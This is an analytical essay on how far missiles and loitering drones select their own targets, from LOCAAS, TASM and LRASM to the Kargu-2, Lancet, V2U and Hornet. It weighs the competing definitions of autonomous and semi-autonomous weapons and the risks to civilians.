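The United States built a small cruise missile called the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. It grew out of the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and then drove off to hide. Work writes that LOCAAS could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It could search a larger area if the area was closer, because it had more fuel left.

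Work gives no search time. Public descriptions generally gave the missile about half an hour of total flight, so it would have had well under half an hour to search after a 70-mile approach. That is short compared with the Harpy's search time, but the search area of 62 square miles is roughly 2,300 times the ground that the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's 40 skeets cover. At the density assumed in the earlier search-area calculation, one stray matching vehicle per 100 square km, an area that size would contain one or two of them.

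Brimstone's users normally had reason to think a particular formation was in the search area. LOCAAS was meant for launchers that nobody had been able to find, so its users would have chosen a class of target and an area to search.

The Pentagon never fielded it. Work says it passed its tests, but that defence leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. Gubrud (2015), who wants such weapons banned, says it was cancelled amid concerns about reliability, controllability and legality. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in the SIPRI survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, write that the weapon's full autonomy was reportedly one of several reasons for the cancellation.

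Gubrud writes that the programme ended in 2005, but the SIPRI survey dates it from 1990 to 2007. In 2014 Scharre wrote that a newer version with a person in the loop was in development. The most likely explanation for the different dates is that the autonomous weapon and its successors shared a name but ended at different times.

Work treats the cancellation as evidence that the US military will give up a promising weapon it cannot trust. That seems fair up to a point, since people on both sides of the debate agree that control was a real concern. But programmes are cancelled for several reasons at once, and the army also dropped the BAT version of ATACMS, which Work classes as semi-autonomous. The later LOCAAS and the dual-mode Brimstone both addressed the concern about control by bringing a person back to look at the vehicle.

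### Civilian vehicles, wrecks and surrendering crews

Civilian traffic is the easiest of the three problems for a seeker, at least when the enemy drives tanks. Brimstone's radar can reject a car or a lorry near a tank column if its library contains only armour, and its operators can end the search before a main road. A skeet probably gets less information because it spends only moments above each vehicle, but it covers so little ground that a person can check for traffic first. LOCAAS had neither advantage over its whole search area, because anyone able to watch all 62 square miles would also have found the launcher.

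These weapons all do badly once the enemy uses ordinary vehicles. Someone could add pickups to the target library, but the weapon would then attack civilian pickups too. Raising the required match does not solve this, because an enemy pickup and an identical civilian one match equally well at any threshold. Gubrud also notes that designers cannot require certainty before an attack, because the weapon would then never hit anything.

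A wrecked tank is harder for a weapon to reject than a car because it may still have the shape of a tank. A cold wreck should not attract an infrared sensor, but a burning one might, and radar may respond to both. Attacking a wreck mostly wastes ammunition, but it is dangerous when medics are treating a crew beside the vehicle or civilians are salvaging parts after the fighting has moved on. A salvo whose missiles arrive together largely avoids the problem, but a second salvo fired into the same area has to search among the wrecks left by the first. LOCAAS would have encountered more wrecks with each day of fighting in its search area.

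Target profiles do not include signs of surrender. The law of war protects soldiers who clearly show that they are giving up, for instance by climbing out with their hands raised, but their tank still looks like a tank on radar. When a laser is guiding the missile, an operator who sees the surrender in time can move the laser spot to empty ground. This may no longer work once Brimstone's radar has taken over the tracking.

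A pilot who drops an ordinary bomb can't call it back either, but can look at the tanks before releasing it, so only a surrender during the bomb's fall would come too late. The same is true of a Sensor Fuzed Weapon released over a column in plain view, and nearly true of a Brimstone salvo fired at a column that a drone is still watching. With LOCAAS, the crew might have surrendered before the missile was launched, and nobody would have been looking at them when it found their vehicle.

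## Long-range anti-ship missiles and the dispute over their classification

An anti-ship missile's seeker can find it hard to pick out the right ship, because the missile flies much farther than Brimstone and ships move and turn while it is in flight, though warships are larger and fewer than tanks, which should make the task easier. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy pilots fired Exocet missiles at a British carrier group and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship that Britain had taken over to carry helicopters and stores, killing twelve of its crew.

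*Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, a reconstruction that draws on research by Gordon Brooks, describes how the pilots flew in low and climbed twice to use their radar. On the second climb they detected one small ship with two large ones behind it. They chose the largest contact, fed its data to the missiles, fired and turned for home. That contact was probably the aircraft carrier HMS Hermes.

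The British ships had about three minutes to react. A ship moving at 30 knots covers only 1.5 nautical miles in that time, so the target was still close to where the pilots had detected it. But Hermes had turned its bow toward the missiles, which made it a smaller radar target. The Atlantic Conveyor should have turned its stern to them but ended up almost side-on, perhaps because someone on Hermes meant to order a turn of 40 degrees but sent a course of 040. Chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, may have distracted the missiles' seekers at first. When they searched again, the Atlantic Conveyor was the larger radar target of the two ships ahead. Witnesses on Hermes saw the missiles come straight at the carrier and then veer away.

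If the reconstruction is right, the pilots and the missiles both targeted the largest radar contact, but within three minutes a different ship had become the largest. The pilots wanted the largest contact because it was likely to be a carrier, while the missiles could respond only to the size of the radar return.

A British minister gave Parliament a vaguer account (Hansard, 1983), saying that Argentina had fired the missiles at the carrier group as a whole, and that they failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor "at the edge of their search area". If the pilots chose Hermes, the missiles hit the wrong ship, but if they chose the group, the ship hit was part of the target, since a flotilla can be a specific target group under the later US rule. The Exocet would count as semi-autonomous in both cases. The Atlantic Conveyor was probably a lawful target because it carried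 military helicopters and cluster bombs, which makes this case less troubling than that of the Harpoon that hit an Indian freighter off Hawaii.

### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), in service from 1982 to 1994, could attack Soviet ships far beyond the horizon. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in Parsch's missile directory, describes a radar guidance system very similar to the Harpoon's. The crew fired the missile in the general direction of the target. Some distance short of the target's expected position, the missile began weaving from side to side, searching for enemy radar emissions and using its own radar to lock on to a ship.

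This search used a lot of fuel. The missile could fly about 450 nautical miles, but its effective range was only about 250, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2020). The U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society, gives its speed as Mach 0.75, or roughly 500 knots at sea level. At that speed, it would take about half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles.

A ship that can travel at 30 knots in any direction may be up to 15 nautical miles (28 km) away after 30 minutes, so the search area, calculated as for tanks, is a circle of about 2,400 square km. That assumes the report of its position was current at launch. According to Naval Gazing, reports usually took less than an hour to get from the sensor to the firing ship, down from the several hours typical of the early 1970s. But if a report was an hour old at launch, the ship could be anywhere in an area of about 22,000 square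 km, slightly larger than Wales, when the missile arrived.

Suppose merchant ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 2,000 square km. The smaller circle would contain 1.2 of them on average, with a 30% chance of none, and the larger would contain about 11. These averages are upper limits, because warships rarely go at full speed in an arbitrary direction, and a missile doesn't search the whole circle. Still, they help explain why naval officers disliked the weapon.

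Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the TASM, explained the problem to Scharre for *Army of None*. The missile outranged the sensors of the ship that fired it, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target. Unless that aircraft kept watching, nobody could be confident that its report would still be accurate when the missile arrived. Widening the search made the missile more likely to find the target, but also more likely to find a merchant ship first, and it could not reliably tell them apart. McGrath thought commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but he called the TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire" in anything short of that.

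He was also reluctant to waste an expensive missile on an area that might be empty. Other officers had told Scharre that they had no good way of knowing where to send the TASM, though he called this evidence anecdotal. The two explanations are compatible, since a position that is several hours old is not much better than none. Press accounts also link the missile's retirement to a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. That explanation seems weaker, because *Tomahawk*, a naval training text, lists nuclear warheads only for the land-attack version.

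Scharre calls the TASM the first operational fully autonomous weapon. That may be right if the missile was sent to a patch of ocean where Soviet ships were likely to be. But McGrath describes a missile for use against a ship that someone had already found, with a search pattern to make up for the ship's movement. In 2014 Scharre wrote that the TASM would have been a homing missile if the Navy had been able to cue it properly. If so, it was autonomous partly because its crews had poor information.

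McGrath said he would most want a future missile to have a data link, so that people could update the target's position in flight. The Navy has since made some progress towards this. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4* describes a plan to add a seeker to some existing Tomahawks, which already have a data link, to make a new anti-ship version.

### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) also has a data link, but its designers expected an enemy to jam it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the missile with the Navy and Air Force. Scharre gives its range as up to 500 nautical miles, compared with 67 for the Harpoon. At the TASM's speed, flying that far would take an hour. If the link failed at launch, a 30-knot ship could be anywhere within an area of about 9,700 square km when the missile arrived. If it failed ten minutes before arrival,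 the area would be about 270 square km.

A B-1 bomber launched an LRASM off southern California in 2013. Its crew directed it at first, but halfway to the target it cut communication with them. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), a front-page New York Times article, reported that the missile then "decided which of three ships to attack" and hit an unmanned 260-foot freighter. The word "decided" annoyed one side of the debate and pleased the other. The test result could have come from a missile that looks for one ship matching a description people have given it, or from one that compares three ships and picks the best target.

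Lockheed's own description of the missile has also changed. According to *Army of None*, the company's website used the word "autonomous" three times before Markoff's article, then replaced it in several places with "semiautonomous", and eventually dropped both words. The later text said the missile could use "gross target cueing data" to find and destroy its "predefined target" without communications. As Scharre points out, a predefined target could be a specific ship that a person has chosen or a type of ship, and the missile would be semi-autonomous only in the first case. When the blog Etopia News (2015) asked Lockheed whether it considered the missile autonomous, the company did not respond.

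Scharre settles the question with a promotional video from Lockheed, which he describes step by step:

1. A satellite finds a group of enemy warships, and a sailor on a US destroyer launches two missiles at a cruiser in the group. A fighter launches a third at an enemy destroyer.
2. The missiles receive updates, first directly from the ship and then by satellite, until they enter an area where neither communications nor GPS works.
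3. They follow a planned route but detour on their own around two unexpected threats.
4. Near the target area, one missile's sensors detect five objects. The missile estimates where its target could have moved to, which leaves three.
5. It scans the three and settles on one. The caption says "Criteria match".
6. The missiles drop to just above the water, scan the ships once more to confirm their targets, and attack.

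Scharre concludes that the missile does not choose its target, because people chose the cruiser and the destroyer at the start and the sensors only confirm which ships those are. This is a fair reading of the video, but the video is an advertisement, and in it the cruiser is still there when the missile arrives. The case is harder if the cruiser has left and another warship of the same class has taken its place. A missile that attacked the replacement would be attacking a ship that matched a description, though no one had chosen that particular ship. If only dissimilar ships remained, a missile that turned away would fit Scharre's account, but one that attacked the closest match would be choosing a target in any ordinary sense. Officials at DARPA and Lockheed declined to explain how the missile selects targets, saying the information was classified.

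The Pentagon classifies the LRASM as semi-autonomous, as it confirmed to Markoff. Gubrud, a physicist who had already criticised the directive's definitions, had asked officials the same question at a DARPA event in December 2013 and got no answer. The label is easier to defend if people launch the missile at an enemy flotilla, because the US rule allows a weapon to choose among the members of a selected group, though this does not extend to a merchant ship that sails through the group.

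The Air Force declared the LRASM ready for early use on the B-1 bomber in December 2018, and the Navy did the same for its F/A-18 fighters in November 2019. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet gone through the senior review for autonomous weapons, so the LRASM must have reached the bombers without that review.

### Who decides that a ship matches

Markoff's article set off a public argument. The version reprinted by the Deccan Herald quoted Gubrud calling the LRASM "artificial intelligence outside human control". Scharre, who had led the drafting of the US directive, acknowledged that it was "valid to ask if this crosses the line". A week later, Scharre and Horowitz (2014) asked in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* whether the homing torpedoes and missiles that nearly every modern military uses are "killer robots" too. Gubrud wrote a reply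 in December, and the two sides were still answering each other the following April.

In February 2015 Scharre and Horowitz proposed defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets or groups "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They defined an autonomous weapon as one intended to select and engage targets where no human has made that decision. This removes the overlap in the official wording, because both definitions now concern what people intend.

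They also avoided using the word "decision" for anything a weapon does, because it raised "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". They focus instead on the difference between two human decisions. Someone who fires a missile at a cruiser has decided that this cruiser should be destroyed, while someone who sends a weapon to hunt for cruisers has decided only that some cruiser should be. A better seeker doesn't change this, and may help the missile hit the ship the person chose.

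Gubrud replied that machines plainly do make decisions, regardless of one's views on free will. As the missile approaches an unknown ship, its antenna and infrared sensor collect signals that vary with the angle of view, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures. Its computers compare these signals with a database and score the match. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks. Gubrud considers this the lethal decision and argues that the missile alone makes it.

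He draws on Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for real things. A shooter, human or robot, likewise aims at an image. There may be nothing behind it, or something other than the enemy that somebody decided to attack. When a person far away selects a cruiser and the missile later searches for it on its own, the selected cruiser becomes a "Platonic ideal", and the missile can only compare shadows with that idea.

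The argument is persuasive against the view that selecting a ship settles which ship gets hit, and the Atlantic Conveyor is almost a perfect example. But it applies to people as well, as Gubrud admits. The Argentine pilots also aimed at a shadow, a large contact on a radar screen, and even a sailor watching live video sees only an image. So the cave analogy doesn't by itself explain why a missile's target identification should worry us more than a pilot's. A better reason is that a person can question the match. A pilot who learns that a hospital ship is nearby can hold fire even if the contact looks right, whereas a missile can take that fact into account only if someone has programmed it to.

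Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, criticizes the definitions on different grounds in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015). She divides a weapon's work into triggering, targeting, navigation and mobility, and notes that fire-and-forget weapons can do all of these to some extent on their own. They count as semi-autonomous only because a person "pre-selected" the target at some point. She then imagines weapons that learn from training data. Because a person chose the data, armed forces might say that a person had pre-selected the weapons' targets too. The directive did not define "operator", so the term could cover a programmer, the airman who presses the button or the commander who gives the order. Any weapon could then be called semi-autonomous, and the distinction would be one "without difference".

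The 2023 directive blocks the most extreme version of this. A programmer who picks thousands of images of warships has chosen a type of target, which the directive now distinguishes from a specific target group. That distinction does not help with the LRASM, because a sailor has chosen one ship and the missile has to recognise it. Roff later summed up the remaining difficulty in a question to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" Scharre interprets the five objects in Lockheed's video as detection, while Gubrud sees selection in the same video. They agree about what the missile does, so more technical detail would not settle the whole dispute, though it would help to know what happens when the chosen ship is missing.

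A more recent exchange is about how much a human needs to have decided. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that an autonomous weapon is still a human tool because people determine what kinds of people and objects it will attack, even if they cannot know each target beforehand. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to him, doubts that programming a system in this way is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Scharre and Horowitz don't require a decision in the moment, but they would find Heller's standard too weak, because they think a weapon is autonomous when people choose only the kind of target.

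### What the definitions leave out

Scharre and Horowitz's definition, unlike Gubrud's, distinguishes firing at a known target from sending a missile to search for ships in general. This distinction mattered to the people who had to fire these weapons. McGrath wanted to know that there was a real target before he used up a missile. A commander can also consider whether a known target is worth attacking and what else is near it, but cannot do this for a ship the missile has yet to find.

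Horowitz and Scharre's definition is a much weaker guide to whether the missile will attack the ship the commander chose. A person can decide on one cruiser and fire either a missile that recognises only "large ship" or one that can tell this cruiser from every other vessel in the area. Both missiles are semi-autonomous because the human decision is the same, but the second is much more likely to attack the chosen cruiser. The definition also sets no time limit. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, suggests that cruise missiles that loiter for days, programmed to attack particular people or ships, could raise new questions. He calls these missiles autonomous, but his and Scharre's definition would seem to make such a missile semi-autonomous if a person had decided on the particular ship, however many days it searched.

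Gubrud would replace the distinction with "autonomy without mystery". In his view, a weapon is operationally autonomous if it needs no further human intervention to complete an attack. If it does what its operator wanted, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." He calls weapons that need only a human "Go" nearly autonomous, since someone could easily modify them to work without it.

This definition has a practical advantage that its critics tend to overlook. An inspector can find out whether a missile needs an operator after launch, but not what a sailor intended when firing it. The definition also draws attention to the period after the last human input, which is when the Harpoon and the Exocets went wrong. But it groups a Brimstone that flies for half a minute with a Harpy that circles for hours, and a missile already locked on to its target with one that has yet to find it. Classifying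 a weapon as operationally autonomous therefore tells us very little about its risk of hitting the wrong ship.

### Old weapons and Gubrud's list of exemptions

Scharre and Horowitz object mainly that Gubrud's definition covers weapons in use since the 1940s, beginning with the German Wren torpedo. They think a definition that includes so many existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", because the worry is about something new. Horowitz adds in his 2016 essay that nearly everyone in the debate agrees that autonomous weapons differ fundamentally from those in use today. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also argues that critics of autonomous weapons define them too broadly.

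This argument is somewhat circular. A definition that includes homing missiles will look wrong if we decide in advance that autonomous weapons mostly don't exist yet. Gubrud disagreed that they don't. In an email that Etopia News published in March 2015, he wrote that the arms race had already begun and consisted "almost entirely" of weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. He accused Scharre and Horowitz of not wanting effective arms control, and some campaigners of finding it more convenient to treat killer robots as a future problem.

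The campaigners wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and critics asked whether they were changing their aims by criticising missiles that already existed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Missile Systems and Human Control* answered that its members could question new weapons while monitoring how armed forces used them. It also noted that Human Rights Watch called such missiles "precursors" to fully autonomous weapons. This allowed campaigners to criticise the LRASM without saying that it was one of the weapons they wanted to ban.

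Gubrud accepts that nobody could plausibly ban every weapon his definition covers. One solution would be to exempt old weapons, much as a gun ban might exempt antiques. He prefers a treaty that lists and describes the permitted classes:

- Landmines and missiles that fly to coordinates could fall outside the treaty, since other treaties have dealt with them.
- Automated defences against incoming munitions could stay under human supervision, with limits on range and no automatic return fire.
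- Nearly autonomous weapons would need an accountable operator to approve each attack, including any judgment that sensor data shows the target somebody had selected. An encrypted record could prove that this had happened.

He would ban hunter-killers such as the LRASM and the cancelled LOCAAS outright or, failing that, strictly limit them. He would allow no autonomous weapon to search for a general class of target or rank targets according to the situation.

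Exemptions are a reasonable answer to the objection about old weapons, because treaties often define a category broadly and then make exceptions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, exempts submunitions that pick out single vehicles. But Gubrud's examples do not include the ordinary homing missile, the weapon the two sides were arguing about. An operator has no way to approve a Harpoon's match, and the missile's seeker responds to ships in general. Read strictly, Gubrud's rules would forbid both the Harpoon and the LRASM. If he wants to allow one and not the other, he needs to explain how they differ.

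A treaty could draw the line by the size of the area a missile must search. It might exempt a homing missile only if someone had observed the particular target within the last ten minutes before the seeker switched on. In that time, a 30-knot ship could reach any point in a circle of about 270 square km. A Harpoon fired at a ship in view of its own side's sensors would pass, and a TASM at long range would usually fail. An LRASM would pass or fail depending on when it lost its link, so it would need to break off the attack if it had been out of contact for too long. This rule would address Scharre and Horowitz's concern with the human decision and Gubrud's demand for something an inspector can check, at least if the missile kept a record. It would not have saved the Atlantic Conveyor, which the Exocets reached about three minutes after the British detected them. Nor would it have saved the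 crewman on the Jagvivek, because a Harpoon's whole flight lasts less than ten minutes.

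## Drones with onboard target recognition in Libya and Ukraine

An anti-ship missile searches open water for a few large objects, while small drones now search roads, fields and villages, where most vehicles could belong to either army or to a civilian. Many of these drones carry a camera and an image classifier, which is software trained on labelled pictures to tell, for example, a tank from a tractor. Armed forces can use this software to follow a target that a person has chosen or to look for one that nobody has chosen.

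To have a drone follow a chosen target, an operator marks a vehicle on the drone's video feed, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. If a jammer cuts the radio link, the drone completes the attack alone. This resembles lock-on before launch, because the software is already tracking a particular object when the person gives up control. The operator's choice may be better informed than a pilot's, since the operator sees the target up close and chooses it shortly before impact.

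A drone can also fly to an area and attack whatever its classifier recognizes as a target. Horowitz described such a weapon to Schneider, one that checks object after object until it finds a Russian tank. The Harpy attacks in much the same way but can find only radars, whereas engineers can train a classifier to recognize anything they have enough pictures of, including trucks, parked aircraft and people.

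Some attacks fall between selection by a human and selection by the drone. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for the target by itself if the link fails. This preserves the operator's choice quite well if the search takes five seconds, because a truck driving at 60 km/h moves only about 80 metres in that time. After ten minutes, the truck may be 10 km away, and a different truck may be standing where the operator saw the first one.

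### How training changes the target profile

A planner who loads a HARM with the signal of an SA-6 radar can foresee that the missile will match any SA-6, including a friendly one, even when the planner can't prevent that mistake.

An image classifier's target profile is spread across a very large number of numerical weights, so a planner cannot read it as a list. Engineers label the objects in a set of pictures, then run a program that adjusts the weights until the output usually agrees with the labels. In flight, the software scores each object in the camera's view, and the drone treats a score above some threshold as a match. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in mud, the classifier may be responding partly to mud, and its makers may not find out until someone flies the drone over a dry road.

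Part of the pre-selection therefore happens long before launch. The operator chooses an area, a time and perhaps a category such as "tank", but the engineers have already determined what the system will count as a tank through the pictures they trained it on. Roff worried in 2015 that armed forces would describe this as a person choosing the target. The 2023 US directive rules out that description for American weapons but does not bind Ukraine or Russia.

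Horowitz calls the algorithm in his example deterministic, meaning that the same picture always gives the same answer. This offers limited reassurance in combat, where a drone hardly ever receives the same picture twice. Snow, smoke, netting or a metal cage welded over a turret can produce images unlike any in the training set. Engineers can measure how often the software is wrong on new pictures, but the result holds only for conditions similar to the test.

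A classifier that does well in tests can still produce a large share of wrong matches where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. Suppose that it finds 95% of military trucks and wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles. On a busy road with 20 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would produce 19 correct matches and 10 wrong ones, so about a third of its matches would be civilian. On a track near the front with 20 of each, about 1% would be civilian. If winter weather raised the rate of wrong matches to 3%, the civilian share on the busy road would rise to 61%.

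Designers can reduce some of these errors by requiring a match in several consecutive video frames. That helps with a brief glitch, but not with a civilian lorry of the same model as an army lorry, which will match in every frame. Choosing a road with little civilian traffic would do more to prevent that error.

Learned recognition also has advantages. The template-matching software that SIPRI surveyed in 2017 could mostly recognise only large, well-defined objects. A good classifier may tell one model of tank from another at an awkward angle, and may well make fewer mistakes overall. But its makers can't predict which mistakes it will make. For this reason, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the 2023 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, recommends that states ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions. The ban seems too broad, because read literally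 it would also cover software that only follows a truck an operator has marked.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that drones have hunted people without human supervision comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces supporting the UN-backed Government of National Accord routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a UN report of more than 500 pages, describes the retreat in a single paragraph. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints that paragraph in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page of its legal casebook.

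The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a seven-kilogram quadcopter that has a range of 10 km and can fly for 30 minutes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to the operator, which amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

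Because the paragraph uses the word "or", it does not commit the panel to saying that a Kargu-2 hit anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people. The panel also did not state outright whether the Kargu-2s were flying in autonomous or manual mode.

A drone can attack without a data link by flying to coordinates, following an object that an operator has marked, or searching for something that matches a target description. In a 2018 video, STM advertised a fire-and-forget attack on coordinates that the operator enters, and showed the drone detecting and hitting a parked pickup truck. Only the word "find" in the panel's paragraph clearly suggests a search, and the paragraph gives no evidence for one.

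STM denied the account, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". He said the company used autonomy mostly for navigation and also to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart.

STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", which makes its denial less convincing. After the UN report came out, the company dropped such language and said that the operator fully controls each strike. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* concludes that STM most probably changed its description of the drone and not the drone itself. That seems right given the timing, so a Kargu-2 could plausibly have attacked on its own in 2020, though nobody has publicly established that one did.

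### Switchblade and Lancet

The evidence for the Switchblade, a small tube-launched loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, is clearer. The Switchblade 300 carries an anti-personnel warhead and can fly for about 15 minutes. The heavier Switchblade 600 is for use against armoured vehicles and can fly for about 40 minutes. By July 2022 the United States had promised Ukraine 700 Switchblade 300s and ten Switchblade 600s.

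A Switchblade operator confirms a target on the video feed, and the software then tracks it even if it moves. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link to the operator, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. This is clearly a semi-autonomous attack under the US rule, because a person selected the individual target.

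AeroVironment could probably make the Switchblade more autonomous. In a blog post for the ICRC, Bode and Watts quote the company's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". His statement is good evidence of what AeroVironment thinks it can build, but it doesn't show that anyone has used a Switchblade that way.

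It is harder to tell how Russia uses the Lancet-3, a 12-kilogram loitering munition with a range of 40 km. Russian forces began using it in large numbers in October 2022. It transmits video, so an operator can inspect a target before the attack. But its maker, ZALA Aero, advertises that it can locate and strike "a given target" autonomously, and some reports describe it flying to a holding area and finding a target there with its camera.

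"A given target" is ambiguous in the same way as "predefined target" in Lockheed's description of the LRASM. It could mean one howitzer that a reconnaissance drone has found, or howitzers in general. Footage of attacks doesn't resolve this, because a Lancet diving on a howitzer looks the same whether a person or the software selected that howitzer.

Claims about a drone's AI can also come from a misreading. In 2022, many English-language articles said the KUB, another ZALA drone that Russia used in Ukraine, uses AI to recognise targets. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* traces this to a fact sheet about recognition technology ZALA was developing, which does not mention the KUB. The KUB's maker says operators set its target coordinates by hand or from an image. If the image shows a type of target, the KUB might search for a match, but it is unclear whether an operator would then have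 to approve the attack.

### Guidance for the last stretch in Ukraine

Jamming gave Ukraine a strong reason to put guidance on the drone. Most of its small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching the camera feed. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian forces jammed these drones constantly, and that some Ukrainian weapons can now continue to the target if the link to the pilot fails in the last kilometre. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 36 seconds.

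Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is rough, since it seems to rest on accounts from the people who build and fly the drones rather than on controlled trials, but even half that improvement would be important.

Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The total counts only hits and combines drones with and without onboard guidance, so it can't show how often drones with onboard guidance hit their targets. Nearly 240,000 of the hits were on people, and about 91,000 were on light and heavy vehicles. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can spend them on more equipment.

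A source close to the US company Perennial Autonomy told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that by April 2026 Ukraine's drone forces had been sent tens of thousands of the company's Bumblebee FPV quadcopters. The Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets, and the operator chooses one.

The operator's choice is real, but the software has narrowed it. If it draws boxes around three vehicles, a tired operator may not look for a fourth or check whether all three are military. This is somewhat like a HARM shot in self-protect mode, where the pilot may do little more than accept the target the computer ranks first. A Bumblebee's operator has the advantage of video, but how much it helps depends on how long the operator has to look at it.

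CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not locate, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. There is strong pressure to make them do so, partly because of jamming and partly because of the labour each attack requires. CSIS's 2026 paper says that a single FPV attack takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who approves the strike. An army that launches hundreds of thousands of drones a month would save a great deal of labour by automating more of this work.

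### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could also use onboard software to correct its path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets through its camera, and detonate on impact.

If a drone ranked two bombers and flew into the higher-ranked one, the software determined which aircraft was destroyed. But the US rule allows a weapon to choose among the members of a selected group, and aircraft parked on a particular airfield are one of the clearest examples of such a group. They can't scatter in the few minutes an attack takes, and few civilian objects stand among them. The operators could be about as sure of hitting what they had selected as a pilot who drops a Sensor Fuzed Weapon on a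 tank column in plain view.

Spiderweb is weak evidence that armed forces can trust target recognition software elsewhere. A bomber on a runway is large, has a distinctive shape and stays still, whereas an army truck on a public road is smaller, less distinctive and often moving.

### The V2U and the Hornet

Russia's V2U is a stronger candidate for a drone that selects its own targets. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control.

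CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest with the V2U. But later in the same paper, it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The first statement is more careful because it describes what drones can do, while the second is part of an argument that the United States should move faster.

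Ukrainian intelligence can examine wreckage, so it is a reasonably good source on what a V2U carries, although Ukraine is a party to the war. Wreckage doesn't show whether an operator was choosing targets over a working link. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the V2U can select targets, but poor evidence of how often it does so.

Ukraine has made the largest known use of drones that may search for their own targets. It used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in about three months, or roughly 110 a day, according to a defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. Perennial Autonomy makes both the Hornet and the Bumblebee. The Hornet has a polystyrene body and a two-metre wingspan, and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian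 convoys*.

Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said in May that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away", and that AI would then direct them onto Russian military targets as the drones found them. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) also reports him saying that the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

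If nobody approves the individual attacks, the crews are choosing a class of target and an area, as they would with a Harpy. Without fresh information, they could hardly choose a particular vehicle 100 miles away. A Hornet hits its target at about 200 km/h, and even at that speed the whole way, the flight would take 48 minutes. In that time, a truck driving at 60 km/h could travel 48 km in either direction along the road.

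An operator may approve many of the Hornet's attacks. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* describes a data link on unusual frequencies and says that the cameras can acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres, after which the Hornet dives by itself. At 200 km/h, the dive takes five to nine seconds. If an operator looks at the target and approves it just before the dive, the attack is semi-autonomous, and the operator has chosen the target only seconds before impact.

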